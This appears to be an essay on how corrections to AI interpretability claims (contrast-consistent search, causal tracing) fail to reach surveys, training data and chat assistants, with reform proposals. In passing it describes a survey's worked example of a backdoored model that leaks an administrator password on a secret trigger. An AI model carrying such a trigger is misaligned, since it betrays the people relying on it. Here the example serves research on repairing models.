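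Outsiders made the correction to contrast-consistent search (CCS), and it also did well on the forums. Google DeepMind researchers announced their critical paper in their own post (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023, *Discussion*), which was then narrated on LessWrong's podcast of curated and popular posts. The post has 83 points on the Alignment Forum, compared with 39 for the company's announcement of gated autoencoders. It is also blunter than most criticism, reporting a poll in which the paper's authors put the chance that CCS would not directly help with alignment at more than 95%, and the chance that similar methods would not at 70%.

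Some of the claims being corrected were never in the original paper. In an earlier critique, *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Fabien Roger called the research promising but said people "often got a bit carried away" with what they took from the results. Readers who had heard a looser version of the findings in conversation could easily miss a correction to the paper.

Researchers who still work on the problem know about the critique. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), including Roger, tested newer methods for getting a model to reveal what it knows. Their LessWrong post cites the original CCS paper together with DeepMind's findings about it. This adds one citation to each paper's raw count, although the researchers were plainly aware of the critique.

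## Superseded claims in surveys, explainers and language-model training data

Specialists such as Canavan and colleagues tend to hear about critiques of a method, but newcomers are more likely to learn about the method from a survey, a textbook or a chat assistant. A correction reaches them only if the survey or textbook writer noticed it, or if it was in the assistant's training data.

### Two claims in three surveys

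Two claims from the earlier disputes are old enough to track through later surveys. One is that contrast-consistent search (CCS) finds what a model knows, and the other is that tracing and editing show where a model stores a fact. Full papers had weakened both claims by the end of 2023.

One arXiv search for surveys of interpretability for AI safety returned only two, from 2024 and 2026. A third survey, on honesty in language models, came from a search for the critics' names, so it was almost certain to mention them. It is therefore weak evidence of how often surveys mention these critics.

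Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, explain the critique of CCS well. They cite Farquhar and colleagues for the finding that arbitrary features can satisfy the CCS formula as well as knowledge can, and add that there is "no principled way to select prompts" that would reliably bring out what a model knows. About ten pages later, where they argue that interpretability matters for safety, they cite the CCS paper again, without a caveat, for a way to check a trained model for honesty.

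The survey also cites Meng and colleagues for "locating and erasing sensitive information stored in the model". They locate information with causal tracing, one of a family of methods called activation patching. The survey lists several limits of these methods, including that test inputs take work to design and that models tend to compensate when researchers disable a part. It doesn't mention Hase and colleagues' finding that causal tracing hardly helps researchers choose where to edit a model.

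*A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), written nine months after the critique of CCS, reports that later research "challenged the effectiveness" of the method because it is sensitive to prompts and not very accurate. The survey leaves out the more serious criticism, the proof of a problem in the formula itself that better prompts wouldn't fix. A reader would probably conclude that CCS needs improvement and miss the possibility that it is searching for the wrong thing.

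*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) appeared almost three years after the critique of CCS and almost four years after the critique of causal tracing for facts. Its section on probes covers several well-known pitfalls but leaves out CCS. It does describe causal tracing, and uses it in a worked example of editing a model that gives away an administrator's password whenever a secret trigger appears in the prompt. The procedure traces the model's activations, takes the layer with the strongest effect as "the place that stores this faulty association", and edits that layer.

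*Does Localization Inform Editing?* called this step into question. Barez and colleagues list the paper in their references but don't mention its result in the example or in their section on localising knowledge. They do warn that a model may hold the same information in several places, and that finding an influential component doesn't explain how the model works.

The survey's description is partly right. Hase and colleagues call causal tracing "a reasonable localization method", and they found that edits to layers 4 to 9 worked well even though tracing often identified other layers. But someone who followed the worked example literally would choose a layer on evidence that barely predicts whether the edit will succeed.

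The choice of layer might also depend on how the fact is phrased. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring such edits, traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 when the sentence was about what the tower "is in the middle of", to layer 12 when it began "You can find the Eiffel Tower", and to layer 20 when it called the tower an iconic structure. These few examples are not a systematic test, but they agree with Hase and colleagues.

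Barez and colleagues handle some other disputes much better. They describe a 2023 paper's explanation of how small networks learn group operations (rules for combining things, such as rotations), a 2024 paper that called it incomplete, and a 2025 paper that found both earlier accounts incomplete. They also report that early editing methods had substantial side effects on a model's other abilities. Barez co-wrote the 2023 paper they cite for this, which presumably made the correction easier to remember.

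Three surveys are too few to give a rate, but these three tend to include caveats where they assess a method and omit them where they use it for something else, such as a worked example or a case for the field's importance. Publication status doesn't help readers judge reliability either. Barez and colleagues colour citations in an overview chart by whether the work was formally published, but Meng's paper and Hase's both appeared at NeurIPS, so on that basis they would look equally reliable.

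### Explainers and passing mentions

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a book-length introduction from October 2026, says that activation patching allows "definitive causal claims". This is true in a narrow sense, because if restoring one component brings back the answer "Seattle", that component can affect the answer.

But as Bereska and Gavves explain, this kind of patching shows that a component is sufficient to produce an answer, but not that the model needs it. Suppose two layers can each supply "Seattle". If both are disabled, restoring either one brings the answer back, so each looks like the place where the model keeps the fact. If only one is disabled, the other still supplies the answer. A reader who takes "definitive" to mean that tracing finds a fact's only location would overestimate what the method shows.

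The claim has also spread to philosophy. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a paper on how to read off what an AI system believes, calls causal tracing a widely used method for localising "facts" or "knowledge" and says that model editing "in effect edits a system's beliefs". Thibodeau had argued in 2022 that an edit mostly attaches a new answer to a name, which is much less than changing a belief.

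Research papers that mention CCS as background vary in how they describe it. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* appeared in February 2024, two months after Farquhar and colleagues' paper and seven months after the first full paper against CCS. Its appendix says researchers can use the directions that CCS finds "to elicit latent knowledge". Two months later, *Truth-value judgment in language models* cited CCS together with both critical papers and repeated their point that such probes fail when truth isn't the most prominent feature. That paper is about probes for truth, whereas the February paper is about uncertainty and mentions CCS only for comparison. The ego-depletion studies showed the same difference between specialists and everyone else.

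### Corrected errors in public training data

Someone writing a survey can choose to mention a critique, but a language model learns from whatever text its developers collected, and that text may contain the original claim without the correction.

Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched four public training datasets for errors that an official body had already corrected. The corrections were retractions of scientific papers, verified errata to internet standards, and EU corrigenda, which change the wording of published laws.

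| Corrected text | Dataset | Found there |
|---|---|---|
| EU laws | EurlexResources, a legal dataset | 1,989 of 2,082 errors (95.5%) |
| EU laws | FineWeb-2, web pages in French and Italian | At least 124 of 1,764 errors (7.0%) |
| Internet standards | A sample of FineWeb, web pages in English | At least 60 of 2,321 errors (2.6%) |
| Retracted papers | peS2o, a collection of scientific papers | About 12,200 of 38,422 papers (32%) |

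The legal dataset holds the laws as first published, and Gracia found no corrigenda in it. Many corrections are minor, but 46 of a random 100 changed the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a provision. The count falls to 20 without changes of scope, which are the most debatable kind. The French version of one directive, for example, gave the period for keeping certain records as "at least one year" instead of two.

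The retracted papers are closer to the AI safety cases. Journals had retracted all of them before December 2022. In a sample of 145, peS2o contained no mention of the retraction for 115 (79%), which suggests that it includes roughly 9,700 retracted papers with no warning. Not all of these papers have false findings. Retraction notices often give several reasons, and only 27% of the notices for the matched papers cite errors or unreliable results. Others cite plagiarism or duplicate publication.

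### What models answer, and what a label changes

Gracia also tested five models on 59 questions about serious corrections, without giving them any documents. Each question had one answer in the published text and a different one in the corrected text. Of the 295 answers, 57 gave the erroneous version, 70 gave the corrected one, 167 gave neither, and one was an admission of not knowing. The erroneous answers made up 19% of the total and 45% of those that gave either version (uncertainty range 31% to 60%).

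On one question, about plastic that touches food, all five models answered that a particular test was not mandatory. That matched the published text, but the corrected text makes the test mandatory.

Random guessing between two versions would give an error rate of 50%, so the 45% could mean that the models could not identify which version applied. To check this, Gracia showed them both passages and asked which was correct.

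| What the model saw | Chose the corrected version |
|---|---|
| The two passages alone | 53.4% |
| The passages, with the name of the law and the location of the text | 53.4% |
| The same, with each passage dated and labelled as the original or the corrigendum | 92.9% |

Without labels, the four larger models chose the second passage 82% to 95% of the time. Each pair appeared in both orders, so a model that always chose the second passage, regardless of content, would be right exactly half the time, and 53% is little better than that. With labels, the four larger models chose the corrected version in 99% to 100% of cases, and the smallest model, Mistral 7B, did so in 65%.

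The labelled test was easy because the label revealed the answer. The label was also in the prompt, and Gracia points out that a label in the training data might not have the same effect.

The study has other weaknesses, most of which Gracia reports in detail. One AI model, Claude, did the readings and classifications, wrote the questions and judged the answers. The only human reviewer was a law student, who checked a few examples. Six of the study's quality controls failed. In the first check of the legal search, for instance, only 24 of 30 results were right, and Gracia changed the search rule after seeing the mistakes. The new rule passed with 30 out of 30, but the 95.5% figure depends on that change. Gracia also co-founded the company that develops the measuring tool.

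The study also does not show that the datasets caused the models' wrong answers. Gracia compared a model trained on a legal collection that includes EurlexResources with the model it was built from, and expected the legal model to prefer the erroneous wording at least 5 percentage points more often. The legal model preferred that wording in 53.0% of pairs, compared with 54.6% for the original model. The study also included no questions about passages that had never been corrected, so the models may simply be bad at EU law.

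### Whether models know about retractions

A model's training data might include other reports of a retraction, such as news stories. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three openly available models, without internet access, on 161 retracted articles that had attracted a lot of attention online. The journals had retracted them at least nine months before the models' training data ended, so this was close to a best case. Each model was given the title and abstract of each article and asked whether it had been retracted. The models wrongly answered no for 82%, 84% and 88% of the articles.

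All three models identified the same 14 retractions, when chance would have produced fewer than one such agreement. Together they made only 28 false claims of retraction when given the titles and abstracts of about 34,000 articles that had not been retracted.

The models' explanations were usually wrong, even for articles they had correctly identified. One model attributed the retraction of a superconductivity paper partly to fabricated data, but according to the journal's notice, the paper had misdescribed its materials, measurements and data processing.

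When the models answered that an article had not been retracted, they often explained that its title and abstract didn't mention a retraction. They seem to have checked the text for a notice instead of trying to recall one from training. Thelwall's comparison set accidentally included three articles with "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles, and for these the models got eight of nine answers right when given the full texts. The sample is tiny, but the result fits Gracia's finding that models use a label when one is present.

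A model without a notice could in principle assess the research itself, but these three reported errors far too often. When Thelwall asked them whether ordinary published articles contained "clear errors" in their methods, they answered yes between 58% and almost 100% of the time, depending on the model and the journal. The models date from 2025 and were not the strongest available, so newer ones may do better on both tasks.

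### Why a qualified preprint is harder to flag

People who build training datasets can find most retracted papers automatically, and could then remove them or attach a warning. Crossref publishes the retraction records, and OpenAlex, a free index of research, had marked 392 of the 397 retracted papers that Gracia looked up there.

There seems to be no such list for preprints with weakened claims. The CCS paper has not been withdrawn, so a program that looks for withdrawals will miss it. Farquhar and colleagues cite the paper, but a citation has no field to mark it as a dispute. In peS2o even the citation is usually missing, since only 3 of the 3,001 papers that Gracia checked still had a reference list. Explanations in arXiv's comments field are free text, so a program can't easily pick out corrections there either.

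Another problem with flagging the whole paper is that, like a retraction, it would discredit results that hold up. A useful warning would have to identify the disputed claim, and somebody would have to decide whether the critic was right.

Training data may be more likely to include an objection to a preprint than a correction to a law. A corrigendum is a short notice that a dataset can easily omit. Farquhar and colleagues wrote a full paper explaining what is wrong with CCS, and a large collection of arXiv papers would probably include it along with the original. A model trained on both might learn the objection, but its training data would also include all the papers and surveys that mention CCS without the objection. Nobody seems to have tested models on weakened AI safety claims in the way that Thelwall tested them on retractions.

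### Assistants that can search

Many chat assistants can now look things up before they answer. Thelwall cites a 2025 study suggesting that models without internet access might never take a retraction into account when someone asks about an article's findings. Thelwall expects assistants with web search to do better if they "are allowed to, and do, check online", but neither Thelwall nor Gracia tested any.

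In Gracia's labelled test, the larger models almost always chose the right version once they could see which passage was the correction. This gives an idea of the best that search could achieve, because an assistant must also decide to search, find the correction, and recognise it as one. Search should usually work for a retracted paper, because the notice is linked to the article and the title often begins with "RETRACTED".

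The assistant may never find the correction to a qualified preprint. If someone asks how to locate a fact inside a model, a search could easily lead to Barez and colleagues' worked example, which doesn't mention Hase and colleagues' result. If the search also finds Hase and colleagues' paper, the assistant will at least have the objection in plain words. It will then have to choose between a critique from January 2023 and a survey from November 2026. For EU laws, the assistant should trust the later text, but if it applied the same rule here, it would side with the survey.

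## Proposals for faster and more visible corrections

A chat assistant can pass on a correction only if somebody has found the fault, made it public and attached it to the right claim. In the invented probe example, the student took 42 days to discover the duplicated questions and another 49 to disclose them, and the authors took a further 154 to mark the original paper. Uptake, the stage when people who use the claim learn that it has changed, can take years. Most proposals would shorten only one or two of these delays.

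### A conference track for refutations

Schaeffer and colleagues want NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR to set up a "Refutations and Critiques" track for papers that challenge earlier conference papers. Researchers could also use it to criticise their own work. The precedent is NeurIPS's datasets and benchmarks track, which the conference created because people had too little incentive to work on them.

Reviewers would ask whether a critique is correct and gives evidence that others can check. The critique would have to address something substantial, such as a central claim or a key assumption, without attacking the researchers. Reviewers would also consider how influential the criticised paper is and how much the critique changes what the field believes. The conference would link an accepted critique to the original paper, much as a journal links an erratum.

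The criticised authors would get a chance to respond, and Schaeffer and colleagues think those authors should probably take part in the review "in a unique capacity". Schaeffer and colleagues don't say what that capacity is. Authors can often spot a bad critique faster than any reviewer, but they also have the most to lose, so it matters a lot whether they could delay a decision or only comment on it.

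As a sample submission, Schaeffer's team released a critique of an ICLR 2025 oral, one of the few accepted papers that earn a talk. The paper, by Nguyen and colleagues, presented min-p, a way of choosing a language model's next word. Schaeffer's team re-examined the paper's evidence and ran new experiments with its code, which is more work than most people would do for a forum comment. They concluded that the evidence didn't support the paper's central claim.

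Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the track could attract nitpicking, personal attacks and campaigns against well-known authors. A refutation can also be wrong. Critics of "Ensemble Everything Everywhere", a proposed defence against adversarial examples, at first reported that it wasn't robust, then found errors in their own experiments and revised their claims. Strict review with several rounds of exchange would make such mistakes rarer but slow the track.

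Some papers are too vague to refute. In 2020, Nicholas Carlini complained that InstaHide, which proposes a method for protecting training data, called the method private without defining "private". Without a definition, nobody could show that the claim was false.

The track would probably not shorten the time to first public qualification by much, since critics can already post a preprint at any time. NeurIPS usually takes submissions in early May, so a critic who found a fault in June would have to wait eleven months to submit. The main gains would be a link to the critique on the original paper and credit for the critic. The track's preference for critiques of influential papers is also a drawback, because those papers attract critics anyway.

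NeurIPS published the proposal for a "Refutations and Critiques" track in its 2025 position paper track and discussed it on a panel, according to its *Strengthening the AI Research Ecosystem*. Li (2025) supported the idea in *A Case for a "Refutations and Critiques" Track in Statistics Journals* after finding serious errors in the proofs of two published statistics papers, and suggested that arXiv could host such a track.

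By early December 2026, no large conference appears to have adopted this proposal. The closest equivalent is a reproducibility track at NeurIPS 2026, which NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* calls the first dedicated home for such research inside a major machine learning conference. Authors must first get their study accepted by the journal TMLR, and it remains a TMLR paper after they present it at NeurIPS. The organisers value a careful study that fails to reproduce a result as much as one that confirms it.

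NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* limits the track to studies of work published in top conferences and journals since 2025. That rules out studies of the original papers on contrast-consistent search (CCS) and on editing facts, as well as of any forum post or company research page. Reproducibility must also be the central focus, which suits a failed rerun better than a paper like the one by Hase and colleagues, which accepted the earlier results but disputed the conclusions drawn from them. Neither announcement promises a link from the original paper to the new study.

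### Automatic error checkers

A language model can check a paper for a few cents, which makes it the cheapest way to find errors sooner. *To Err Is Human*, from December 2025, describes a checker in which GPT-5 first lists objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and inconsistent numbers. A second GPT-5 call then examines each one, drops the false alarms and marks any that might change a result or its interpretation. Across 2,500 published papers, the checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. For NeurIPS papers, the average rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025.

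The study's authors went through 316 flagged mistakes in 60 papers and confirmed 263 of them, a precision of 83.2%. To see what the checker missed, they planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, and it caught 60%. If both rates held for all 2,500 papers, the average paper would contain about 6.5 mistakes:

4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60 ≈ 6.5

This figure is rough because all 60 papers had at least one serious-looking flag, and because planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Most of the mistakes were minor. In a more serious one, an ICLR 2018 paper gave a dataset's size as 30 million pairs when it had about 0.3 million.

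Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) set a harder test in *FLAWS*. They had language models plant 713 errors in ICML papers, each meant to undermine one of the paper's key claims, and discarded any error that the model that planted it could find again. The five models tested could each name up to ten suspicious passages. GPT-5 did best, and its ten passages included the planted error 39.1% of the time. Its top three included the error only 19.2% of the time.

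Newer models have done better on other tests. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 180 errors in 15 machine learning preprints from July 2026. GPT-5.5 found 64% of them with a one-sentence prompt asking for a referee report, and 81% with 978 lines of instructions. The same change took Gemini 3.1 Pro from 11% to 51%. These rates aren't comparable with those from FLAWS, which had removed the easy errors.

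False alarms were most common in mathematics. When the leading systems read the unaltered machine learning preprints, 67% of their mathematical objections were false, compared with 3% of their general ones. The checker in *To Err Is Human* has a much better record, perhaps because of its second stage, but its own developers judged its output.

The models flagged "clear errors" in most of Thelwall's articles, even though their instructions were to leave out anything uncertain. Thelwall checked 30 of the articles by hand. Some of the flagged errors weren't errors, and others were real but trivial, such as a missing decimal point. Only two were plausible problems, and those were too complex to settle. Nearly every paper may well contain a mistake, but flagging every paper doesn't help readers decide which ones to trust.

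Checkers also have trouble noticing omissions. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, at about 30 cents a paper, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions. For one of them, Litvak had deleted a paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. The same systems might not notice when an AI safety paper leaves out a failed run or an obvious rival method.

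### Wrong equations and overstated interpretations

The wrong formula in the gated autoencoder paper is the kind of fault these tools look for, because it contradicted a definition on the same page. Overstated interpretations are harder for them to detect. *To Err Is Human* leaves out subjective matters, and Zubeldia and colleagues say their benchmark doesn't test interpretive judgement.

*RIGOURATE* (2026) presents a method that takes claims from a paper's abstract and introduction, retrieves the evidence for them from the rest of the paper, and scores how far the wording goes beyond that evidence. It might have helped catch overstatement about Redwood's injury classifier, because Redwood's own paper reported that adversarial training had not measurably changed the rate of ordinary failures. It might also have helped with CCS, since Emmons needed only the original paper's figures to argue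 that the consistency formula added very little.

Reading a paper can't catch every error, because an interpretation can agree with everything in the paper and still be wrong. The experiment in which CCS learned to detect the word "banana", for example, required somebody to think of a test and run it.

A weak model may not use the evidence even when it is in the paper. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in ICLR submissions, including some claims that went further than the results supported. Two older open models found 12% of the errors, and 22% when the prompt told them to check claims against results and figures.

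*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of the real equation and proof errors in 26 mathematics and computer science papers, and suggests that arXiv could run such a check on every submission. Authors could then act on the flags and fix mistakes before anyone read the paper. At the rates in *To Err Is Human*, they would also get about 0.8 false alarms per paper (4.66 × 0.168). That seems tolerable in a private message, but it would be unfair to post the flags publicly before anyone had checked them. If flags on published papers were also private, authors would decide whether to disclose the errors.

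### Correction labels for preprints and posts

A record like Crossref's retraction data, but for preprints and posts, would have to describe one claim and not the whole work. For CCS it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Work and version | *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, version 1 |
| Claim | CCS finds what a model knows |
| Qualification | Farquhar and colleagues, 15 December 2023 |
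| Type | Overstated interpretation |
| Authors' position | Had accepted that other features might fit |

Authors or critics could submit a label, and an editor would check that the linked work disputes the claim. arXiv, the forums and citation indexes could display the label beside the original. People who build training datasets could attach it to the text, and search assistants could read it before answering. In Gracia's test on corrected laws, larger models nearly always chose the right version when given such a label. Labels would therefore reduce the time it takes to mark a disputed claim and to adopt the correction, but they wouldn't help anyone find a fault.

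The hard part of labeling disputed claims is deciding who has the authority to issue the labels. A journal decides whether to retract its own article, but nobody has that role for a LessWrong post. If labels gave verdicts, an editor would have had to decide whether Schaeffer was right about *Strong Model Collapse*, which depends partly on the definition of collapse. It seems better for a label to record only that a named person disputes a specific claim, with the authors' answer beside it. Even then, rivals could file weak objections to make a paper look unreliable, and some readers would take any label as proof of a fault.

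Finding enough labels would also take work. A language model could search citing sentences for possible disputes, but a person would have to confirm each one. An editor could start with the few hundred most-cited safety papers, which would miss obscure papers but cover most of what surveys and assistants repeat.

### Paid replication

Most replicators get no money and little recognition. In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face and alphaXiv offered a little of both through a 19-day event. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, a guide for coding agents, sets the goal of reproducing the major claims of every paper at that year's conference. Hugging Face promised $20 of computing credit to each of the first 750 people who asked, and offered $4,000 in prizes.

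Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants used agents to examine 2,226 papers and published 6,816 logs of what they tried. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%. Credits and prizes cost at most $19,000, or less than $9 a paper, not counting the participants' time or anything they paid for their agents.

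Publishing the logs shortens the time it takes to discover a problem and to disclose it. The logs are much weaker evidence than a careful replication, because an agent may fail where a person would succeed, or may test a claim on too small a scale. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. Someone still has to work out which "falsified" claims are really false, and $9 does not cover that work.

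An alternative proposal makes replication a condition of publishing. In *The illusion of peer review*, probapproxincorrect suggests that a team planning to submit to NeurIPS should first replicate a paper under review at ICML. Teams would then discover errors before publication, and new citation rules could require people to cite the paper and its replication together, which would help the uptake of corrections. But a small university group can't retrain a large company's model, and a team might have to replicate a direct competitor's work.

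METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in 2025 and 2026 may be the closest thing AI safety has to commissioned replication, though they are more like audits.

### Scheduled author reviews

Authors often know about a weakness before anyone else, so asking them about it is one way to get it disclosed sooner. Machine Learning Retrospectives, held at ICML and NeurIPS in 2020, invited researchers to write about their own earlier papers and correct any mistakes. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, it also accepted papers on how the consensus on a topic had changed.

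An invitation to correct past claims mostly attracts people who are already willing to admit a mistake. A lab or conference could reach others by asking every author, a year after publication, whether they would still make the paper's main claim in the same words. A doctoral student could then answer "only for small models" without seeming to confess to anything, because everyone else would be answering too. If the answer appeared at the top of the paper's original page, readers would also see it when they opened the paper.

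Many authors asked to review an old paper would presumably write "no changes" without rereading it, and some would have left the field. LessWrong's annual Review asks readers instead, but it misses posts they have forgotten. METR's review of its own productivity experiment worked better because METR had collected new data. A lab could require new data for its most cited claims, for instance by rerunning the main experiment on a current model.

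### Which delay each proposal would shorten

| Proposal | Discovery | Disclosure | Marking the original | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refutations track | Slightly, by rewarding critics | Hardly | Yes, with a link | Yes |
| Automatic checkers | Yes, mainly for formulas and numbers | Only if someone publishes the flags | No | No |
| Correction labels | No | No | Yes | Yes, if search tools read them |
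| Paid replication | Yes | Yes, if all results are public | No | Only with citation rules |
| Scheduled author reviews | Only with new experiments | Yes | Yes, if posted on the original | Slightly |

The best remedy depends on what delayed the correction. A checker that tried the two-answer example would have exposed the error in the best-of-*n* formula at once. Shlegeris already had doubts about Anthropic's transformer paper and needed a reason to spend time writing them up. A label on the original CCS paper might have alerted the survey writers who left out the most serious objection.
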